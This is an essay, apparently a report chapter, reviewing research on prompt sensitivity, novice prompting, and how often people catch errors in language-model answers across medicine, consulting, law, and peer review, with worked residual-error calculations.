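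Researchers have often found that small changes in a prompt's wording, or even its spacing, can shift a model's score considerably. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that much of this sensitivity comes from prompts that barely describe the task. For example, a test of whether a model can recognize a favorable movie review might give it the review without a question or a list of possible answers. The model may then continue the review. Researchers can still compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word, but both may be so small that the choice between them is close to random.

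Pecher and colleagues used ten minimal prompts and ten clear ones, which stated the task and the possible answers, for each of seven sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% across the clear ones, while average accuracy was 3% higher with the clear prompts. Clear instructions therefore helped mainly by making accuracy depend less on the exact wording of the prompt.

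There were exceptions, such as sorting news stories by topic, where the clear prompts did worse than the minimal ones. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and half had no training in following instructions, so a current assistant probably varies much less. But the explanation fits Yang and colleagues' finding that compliance with a requirement varies more when the prompt leaves it out.

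*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested whether politeness helps. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were asked 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each, with prompts that began with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o did about equally well overall with both, but one wording scored 61 percentage points higher than the other on one question and 63 points lower on another. Those gaps are too large to be chance, but the reasons are unclear, so a user can't know in advance which wording suits a question.

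Telling the model how to format its answer was more useful. With that instruction, GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly on all 100 attempts, compared with about 22% without it. The share it answered correctly on most attempts hardly changed (47% and 46%). The instruction apparently made GPT-4o more consistent on questions it could already answer, without helping it answer new ones.

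### Techniques that have lost value

Chain-of-thought prompting, the best-known prompting technique, asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad et al., 2026) shows why it now appears to do little. The researchers tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on 398 competition math questions with its reasoning mode off. Asking it to think step by step raised accuracy by 16.0 percentage points over answers that they had started for the model and cut off after a few words. The gain over simply asking for the final answer was only 2.7 points, because the model wrote a long answer to 79% of the questions anyway.

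If w is the share of long answers, the gain left for the user is roughly

(1 − w) × full gain = 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points,

which is close to the measured 2.7. Written reasoning is still valuable, but the user rarely has to ask for it. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and no longer let anyone switch reasoning off.

Examples can make answers worse. Ariel and colleagues showed 29 smaller models five arithmetic questions with answers but no working before asking the real question. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points on average, apparently because the models imitated the examples and stopped writing out their work. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the researchers left no room for reasoning, either with or without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

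Examples that include the reasoning have a similar problem. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples from standard datasets significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. It suggests that matching an example's style and format distracts a model from the problem. For the most advanced reasoning model in the study, even model-written examples gave worse results than no examples.

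Yet Pecher and colleagues found that including two examples of each possible answer was the most dependable way to improve their small models' results. Both findings can be true if examples help mainly by showing the model what the user wants. A labeled movie review does this, but a worked equation gives a strong reasoning model little new information.

The effect of a prompting technique also depends on the model. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on 218 programming tasks. The benefit of structured prompts shrank or turned negative between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but the newer of two small Qwen models still gained substantially from examples. All of these models are now old. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting improved GPT-5-Thinking's performance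 on a planning task but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse. Techniques from old prompting guides are therefore worth testing against a plain request on the current model.

### What beginners get wrong and what training changes

Beginners' difficulties have more to do with the content of their prompts than with special phrasing. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) examined how people without AI expertise try, and fail, to design prompts. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginning programmers struggled to write and edit prompts, even though the problems were at their level and software checked the resulting code for them.

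*Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (Tran, Marwan and Price, 2026) reviews similar studies. In one, students in a first programming course solved 57% of such problems, usually after several attempts. Beginners wrote vague prompts, lacked technical vocabulary and had trouble revising failed prompts. More recent work suggests that the information in a prompt matters more than its vocabulary.

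Tran and colleagues then tested whether a 45-minute lesson would help. The 55 engineering students in the analysis tried eight problems before the lesson and eight after it. Each problem showed only inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers and the same list without the negative ones. The student had to work out the rule and describe it well enough for a model to write the program. Half the sessions, chosen at random, taught prompting with a template that covered the input, the output, the change between them and an example. The other half taught students to read code.

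| Average change after the lesson | Prompting lesson | Code-reading lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | +10.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Confidence in using models | +35.4 points | +21.9 points |

The students who learned about prompting solved nearly one more problem out of eight, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Their confidence rose significantly more than the other group's. The students who had no prompting lesson also became much more confident but solved hardly any more problems than before, so confidence in using a model evidently isn't a good measure of skill.

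*Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor for professional developers who already used coding assistants. Their average score for stating what the output should look like rose from 70.1 to 77.9. The scores are for prompts written before and after the tutoring, so they don't show that the developers got better code.

Lessons like these also teach some programming. The prompting lesson included advice to consider unusual inputs, such as an empty list. Programmers know from experience that empty lists cause trouble, but someone without that experience may not think to mention them, however clearly they write.

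### Members of the public with a medical assistant

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when users don't know the subject. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

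The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
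| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | about 47% | about 43% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, the estimate for the control group is about 47%. Using a model made people worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do.

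In the conversations, information was lost in two stages. When people described the scenario themselves, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was about 69%, down from 95% when the models had the full text. People then named a relevant condition in only about a third of their final answers, so the second loss was larger than the first.

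The second loss arose partly because people failed to distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully answer. A person who doesn't know that a sudden onset makes a headache more alarming has little reason to mention it.

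The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model went wrong by focusing on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, its first suggestion was correct, but it added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone with medical training would probably recognize the second answer as dangerous. One participant, asked to justify a choice, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

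Bean and colleagues collected these conversations between August and October 2024. Current models have more knowledge, and their questions to users may be better. The researchers leave open whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how well the model performs alone and how well people do with its help. The participants were also acting out a scenario. A person with a real headache would be more motivated but wouldn't have a doctor's written summary to consult.

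When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Experiments with simulated users may therefore miss problems that arise when real people leave things out or ignore a good answer.

### Consultants who trusted the wrong answer

In the medical experiment, most people would have named more relevant conditions by following the model more closely. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarizes the results of a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which professionals followed GPT-4 too closely. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of prompting.

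One assignment, developing and marketing a new product, was a task GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier test improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the top half, so on this kind of task the model made up for some lack of skill.

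The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the spreadsheet pointed to one answer and details in the interview notes pointed to another. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial detail in the notes.

| Consultants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| With GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60.0% |

The group with the overview did worst. Harvard Business School attributes the AI users' errors to overreliance on the model, but that doesn't explain why the overview made their performance worse. The overview may have raised the consultants' trust in GPT-4 more than their ability to check its work, much as the engineering students gained confidence faster than skill.

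Lack of knowledge can't explain the result, because random assignment should have made the groups about equally knowledgeable and most of those without AI found the right answer. Many of those with AI presumably could have found it too, but they already had a plausible analysis on the screen. Subject knowledge helps a user catch a model's error only if the user works through the evidence instead of just reading the model's conclusion.

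### Who questions the answer

Data from ordinary use suggest that people seldom challenge a model openly. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviors that the company considers signs of skilled use. In 85.7% of the conversations, users refined their requests instead of accepting the first response. In those conversations, they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as in the rest, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

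The ratio makes questioning sound more common than it is. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the same difference as 14.7 percentage points. The two figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of conversations with refinement and 3% of those without, so even users who kept working on an answer usually didn't ask the model to justify it.

Users questioned Claude's work less when it looked finished. When Claude produced an output such as an app or a document, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Some may have checked the result outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague, which Anthropic couldn't observe.

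These are correlations in a company's data about its own product. A longer conversation gives a user more chances to show any of the 11 behaviors, which alone could explain some of the difference between users who refine and those who don't. The sample excludes one-shot requests, and its users were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. So encouraging people to refine their requests might not lead them to question the answers more.

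Experience seems to help a little. In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference was about 3 points on the same kinds of task, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, country and type of use.

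This may mean people learn to use the model better, but those who got poor results may also have left before they could count as experienced. Early users may already have known more about their subjects. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a confident error that neither the user nor Claude caught could count as a success.

### Whether better models make the skill unnecessary

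Better models have made some prompting skill unnecessary. Someone who has never heard of chain-of-thought prompting now gets most of its benefit automatically. Newer models also guess more unstated requirements, and a model that asked good questions could do more of the work that now falls to the user. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. But a model can't guess private facts, and agents still often ask about the wrong things.

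It's less obvious that users will need to become better judges. If a model is right 95% of the time and the user is right half the time, the user's corrections will often make the result worse. In the medical experiment, a person who gave the model the whole scenario and copied the conditions it listed would nearly always have named a relevant one. But the same person would have chosen the wrong course of action about 44% of the time. In the brand strategy case, the consultants would have done better to ignore GPT-4's answer.

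The more useful skill is knowing which kinds of answer to distrust. A general reminder doesn't seem to teach it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which the warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people verify errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence for this approach. The professor drafting a reference letter, for example, might be told that the model tends to invent clubs and volunteer work, and would then know which sentences to check with the student.

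## How often people catch the errors

A professor who has learned that the model tends to invent clubs must still compare the letter with what the student did. The professor might skip that step or miss an error while doing it, and either would lower the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong. A high catch rate is of little use if the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, is also high. For example, a reviewer who rejects every letter has a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%.

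### Who checks

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did when checking was easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. For each participant, the chatbot was right about three questions and wrong about three. A browser extension logged the sites participants visited.

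Most people checked everything or nothing. Eighty-two participants opened at least one website other than an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. There was no measurable difference in how often people checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Personal habit explained their checking far better, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less.

Participants' descriptions of their own checking did not match the logs. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions and 33 said they always checked, but in the logs 145 of the 199 were at one extreme or the other. Surveys that ask people whether they check AI answers are therefore weak evidence, and a survey by a company that sells AI or checking software is weaker still, because the company has an interest in the result.

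People probably also check answers less often in ordinary use than they did in the logs. A search button beside every answer is a strong hint to check, and most people who opened the survey left once they learned they had to install tracking software, so those who stayed may not be typical.

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers using AI tools for their own work. Nine said they did not trust language models. Six put off checking until they needed the information for something like a thesis or a paper. That is sensible if they did check later, but the sessions were too short to show whether they did. Six noticed mistakes and left them uncorrected. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it didn't matter for the task.

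The researchers most often checked the output when it clashed with something they already knew. They checked selected claims in summaries of papers they had read, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. One researcher met an unfamiliar term and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". If that habit is common, people check least on unfamiliar subjects, where they depend most on the model.

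### Checks that confirm the wrong answer

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study had access to a search engine, but the chatbot's mistakes still affected their answers. The odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Participants who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate than those who visited fewer.

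One question asked which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Researchers showed this in bottlenose dolphins in 2001 and in Asian elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous, and several websites call it the first. A participant who saw the chatbot answer "elephants" could easily find a page that agreed. Yazan and colleagues think people took the chatbot's answer as their starting point and often stopped at the first source that matched. The team chose questions on which sources conflict, so this was a harder test than spotting an invented engineering club, which would have no web page to support it.

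People tend to look for and favor evidence that fits what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from an early version of GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Afterward, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. A group that also received the model's advice on how to research its claims did no better overall. Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments, without a chatbot, in which looking up false or misleading news stories made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true.

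The chatbot's tone also affected people's answers. Half of the participants in the search experiment had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When it was wrong, their odds of choosing its answer were about twice those of people with the neutral version. The warm tone didn't make them check less. It also didn't clearly lower their accuracy, perhaps because some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when they explained their choices, and four of those disliked it.

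Some checks fail for practical reasons. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched researchers search a source for the model's wording and find nothing because the model had paraphrased. Others followed links that led to dead or unrelated pages. One researcher distrusted the chatbot's account of a paper but believed the same tool's label, which wrongly called it a systematic review, and so discarded the paper.

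### Help from AI and the errors it hides

AI assistance might help people catch errors they miss on their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,957 items from eight collections. The tasks included answering factual questions and deciding whether a model was lying or a robot's plan was unsafe. The 416 raters, recruited online, made 35,613 judgments. Some worked unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from a Sonnet model, each with a short reason, in random order. A third group worked with a Gemini model that split the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

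Three people answered each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's. Shi and colleagues compared these with the answers Sonnet and Gemini gave on their own. The table shows how often the groups were right. The middle column is calculated from the published averages and changes.

| Condition | All items | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
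|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | about 76% | 36.7% |
| With three candidates from Sonnet | 61.7% | about 84% | 20.6% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | about 78% | 36.2% |
| With Gemini's division of the task | 64.5% | about 89% | 21.8% |

Judging by the first column, the help made almost no difference. In fact it made a large difference in both directions. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and there the groups gained 7.3 points. It was wrong on the other 34.7%, and there they lost 16.1 points. The overall change is

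0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points.

Sonnet got about 1,370 items wrong. Unaided groups had the right answer to about 500 of those, and groups with help to about 280. The groups with help were also less likely to be wrong where Sonnet was right, which is a benefit if people would otherwise have replaced good answers with bad ones. But if the raters are there to correct the model, the last column matters most, and an evaluation that reported only overall accuracy would miss the drop from about 500 to 280.

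Rating robot plans comes closest to ordinary review, because the rater only has to say whether a plan is safe. Unaided groups recognized 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups with Sonnet's help and 84.9% for groups with Gemini's. Groups with help also wrongly flagged fewer safe plans. But only 11 people did all the unaided rating, so a few careful individuals could account for the difference.

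The way the models helped may partly explain what went wrong. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on its list was right, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one on lie-detection items, and 16% did on items about which reply people prefer. The raters didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about world cultures it filled in 96% of them, so raters mostly ended up reviewing its work.

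These results have several limits. The rates don't describe everyday use, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. A vote among three people is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The unaided raters never saw a model's answer, so 36.7% is how often they solved a problem that the model got wrong. Someone reviewing a single answer might notice an error without being able to fix it.

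The comparison isn't a proper experiment either, because Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in skill. For most tasks, the researchers also don't know whether the unaided raters looked things up online. On two factual datasets, the Sonnet and Gemini models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. Poorer advice may explain part of the loss on those datasets, including a 26.3-point drop in overall accuracy with Sonnet's help on one of them.

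The unaided groups were still right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so a referee who always chose the correct side would have reached 78.0%. Pairing people with either model left more room for improvement than pairing the two models with each other, because the models tended to fail on the same items. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods for choosing between the person and the model, mostly based on confidence. On average, however, these scored 0.3 points below the better of the two on its own.

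### Professionals given wrong advice

Experts should resist bad advice better than online raters do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant mistakes.

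According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in the trial consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the flawed advice was assigned at random, it very likely caused the difference. The training course did not prevent this effect, and because the trial had no untrained group, it is unclear whether the course reduced it.

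*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
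|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with good advice. More experienced readers did better only when the advice was bad, and even then the most experienced were wrong more often than right. The suggestions were simulated and were for reading images, so the figures don't apply directly to chatbots, but they do measure how specialists perform when they believe they have been given a machine's assessment.

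Physicians can answer more accurately with a language model and still accept many of its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model. They also judged whether the model's cited sources supported its answers. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they found no support, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one source supported the answer. Their acceptance of correct advice was also higher when they thought a source supported it, at 77% compared with 34%.

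Physicians trusted both good and bad answers more when they came with a supporting citation. The citation may not explain all of the added trust. A wrong answer with a relevant source is probably more plausible to begin with, and physicians who already believed an answer may have judged its sources generously.

Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't seem to be enough for people to catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The less experienced physicians also had less knowledge for catching the model's errors. Biased answers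 took away much of the benefit, and further analysis by the model did not restore it.

### Why wrong answers get through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can affect diligent people, because trusting the machine is often reasonable. A radiologist who has seen ten correct suggestions has a good reason to trust the eleventh, and following a system that is right 70% of the time can improve a less skilled radiologist's average accuracy. But this trust carries over to the cases where the system fails, unless something in the answer shows that the case is different.

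Good writing removes many of the signals that text is wrong. Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, and that language models write fluently whether or not they are right. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as structure and plausible citations, and accepted well-formed wrong answers. They also mixed up criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness and relevance.

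Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe a related illusion of relevance. An answer often begins by restating the question, which suggests that the rest will address it, and the titles of the cited papers seem to fit. Some researchers discovered only after opening the papers that they did not support the claims. One, who had asked about storytelling, reread the conversation looking for a mistake in the prompt before realizing that the answer had announced papers on storytelling but included none.

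Naito points out that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. One of the 16 researchers checked a quotation because earlier ones had been inaccurate, found it essentially right, and didn't check the next two.

This makes the experimental results harder to apply to ordinary use. The chatbot in the search experiment was wrong half the time, and Sonnet was wrong on about a third of Shi and colleagues' items. Someone who uses a leading assistant for everyday questions will meet far fewer errors and may well catch a smaller share of them. Real consequences raise that share, since a doctor with a patient has more reason to be careful than a volunteer with an invented case.

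### Invented citations in courts and peer review

Lawyers have missed errors in language-model output that they could have caught by looking up the cases cited. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers over citations that ChatGPT had invented. In a child custody dispute in British Columbia the following year, a court ordered a lawyer who had made the same mistake to pay costs and audit all their files.

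Such cases continued after they became well known. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database, maintained by Damien Charlotin, that listed 1,434 cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations as of May 14, 2026. We can't calculate an error rate or a catch rate from this count, because the database can include only hallucinations that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI. But the cases show that a false citation can get past the person responsible for it. Courts have treated these incidents as failures of professional checking and have not accepted the tool's error as an excuse.

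Peer review has let invented references through as well. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. Neither the authors nor the reviewers had caught them. A badly garbled reference to a real paper can look invented, but requiring two per paper makes an innocent slip a less likely explanation.

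Reviewers may not look up references, particularly if they assume that the authors have done so. Some may not have read the paper closely. According to another estimate that Naito cites, 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, were written entirely by AI. A paper can therefore pass several checks without anyone searching for the works it cites.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed researchers meeting the same problem at an earlier stage. One asked three times for sources in a field with little earlier work and received invented references in correct academic format. Another saw neatly formatted references appear and said, "I like the look of that".

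### Warnings and company chatbots

Many organizations now use chatbots to answer customers, patients or employees, often with a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether people notice false answers from these chatbots. They found few studies of real company chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with similar tasks. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which researchers often treat as one step. Nearly all the studies measured the last step, and many assumed the first two without measuring them.

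General warnings had weak and mixed effects. Medical students ignored a warning about ChatGPT's mistakes. In another experiment, a lesson on the unreliability of AI lowered people's trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Stronger interventions can make people doubt good answers too. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures with a model's advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlights on low-confidence words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the model. In some conditions, people became more confident after a bad choice. Naito cites similar findings that people rate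 the same text as less accurate when it is labeled as AI-written, whether or not it is true.

The search experiment shows this tradeoff in individual users. Participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to answer correctly when it was wrong, but much less likely to when it was right. Overall, they lost slightly more correct answers through doubt than they gained. Participants who were more familiar with AI and chatbot terms also did better when the chatbot was wrong, with no clear loss of accuracy when it was right.

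A disclaimer doesn't necessarily protect the organization either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Companies also advertise these systems as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues expect this to weaken any doubt a disclaimer creates.

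Features that make checking easier have worked better than reminders to be careful. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or noticeable inconsistencies. This seems to contradict the finding about physicians and citations, but the difference may lie in what readers found when they checked the sources. A source exposes an error if the reader opens it and sees that it doesn't support the claim, whereas the physicians resisted least when they had looked at a source and judged that it did.

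### What raises the catch rate

If the first answer people see influences them so much, it could help to have them answer before they see the model's advice. Earlier research found that such "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept a suggestion, can reduce reliance on wrong advice. Shi and colleagues recommend testing it with reviewers of AI output but have not done so themselves.

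Answering a question before consulting the model is not enough by itself to catch the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. Each person had four questions, and the model's initial answer to exactly one of them was wrong.

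In those 192 cases, participants reached the right answer 72 times, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had got contradictory replies from the model or pieced together the answer from several replies. Participants therefore caught about one error in five through active questioning, even though the instructions had suggested ways to cross-examine the model. Offering some participants a bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference.

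Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it, and the model influenced them less. Talking to the model multiplied the odds these participants gave to its initial answer by about three, compared with about five for those who had not read the arguments. People who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

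Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the model alone. The four-point difference could be due to chance. The arguments also seem to have reduced the model's influence by a similar amount when it was right, so they may have made people more skeptical in general without making them better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would probably argue more convincingly for a wrong answer.

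Doctors have been about as accurate overall whether they or the AI gave an opinion first. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% when they used conventional resources. In both AI groups, the system then summarized where the two opinions agreed and differed, which may have mattered more than the order. The trial measured overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which order helps clinicians catch more of the AI's mistakes.

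Another approach is to show reviewers the model's evidence but withhold its conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people who saw search results and evidence without a verdict relied on the AI more appropriately than people who saw the verdict. This fits the results from Shi and colleagues' own raters, who correctly answered 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong when they saw no suggestions and 20.6% when they did. But that gap comes from the comparison without random assignment, and the unaided raters saw no evidence from the model either.

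Consulting a second AI tool is less certain to help. In the search experiment, people who tended to use other AI sources were more accurate overall, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used those sources more. People who used other AI sources may have been more capable users. Shi and colleagues also found that Sonnet and Gemini often fail on the same items, so a second tool may be wrong where the first one is.

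A professor checking a reference letter can combine answering first with withholding the verdict, with little extra effort. Before opening the draft, the professor lists what the student did, using memory and the student's record, and then compares the letter with the list line by line. If the letter mentions an engineering club that isn't on the list, the professor can check with the student, however natural the claim sounds in context.

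## How much checking is enough and what it costs

The professor's list should help catch more of the errors in a single letter. Someone responsible for thousands of answers also needs to know how many errors remain after review, and whether reviewing takes more time than the model saves.

### Errors that remain after review

The residual error rate is the share of outputs that are still wrong after review:

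residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, unaided groups correctly answered about 37% of the items that the model got wrong, and groups with the model's help correctly answered about 21%. The table uses those percentages as the share of wrong answers that reviewers would catch.

| Catch rate | Wrong answers left out of 1,000 | Residual error rate |
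|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 5.0% |
| 21% | about 40 | 4.0% |
| 37% | about 32 | 3.2% |
| 80% | 10 | 1.0% |

The reviewer has to catch 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%, to leave only 10. Few reviewers in the experiments came close.

The formula counts an error as gone once the reviewer notices it, which is optimistic. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT chemistry results with the wrong experimental scale. The model at first calculated a yield without pointing out the error. It later identified the problem with the units but kept a conclusion that no longer held at the corrected scale.

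The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer who catches 37% of the errors also rejects 5% of the right answers, the rejected answers will include about 18 wrong ones and 48 right ones. Someone then has to separate them.

### Why extra reviewers add less than expected

Four reviewers who each catch 37% of errors would reach the target if they worked independently. About 16% of errors (0.63^4) would get past all four, leaving about 8 of the 50. Three reviewers would leave 12 or 13. The four would also send back about 176 of the 950 right answers if each wrongly rejected 5% of them and one objection was enough to send an answer back.

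Now suppose that 25 of the 50 errors look right to every reviewer, and that each reviewer catches 74% of the other 25. Each reviewer still catches 37% overall. The four reviewers remove nearly all of the errors they can detect and none of the rest, so about 25 remain, and hiring ten more reviewers would make almost no difference.

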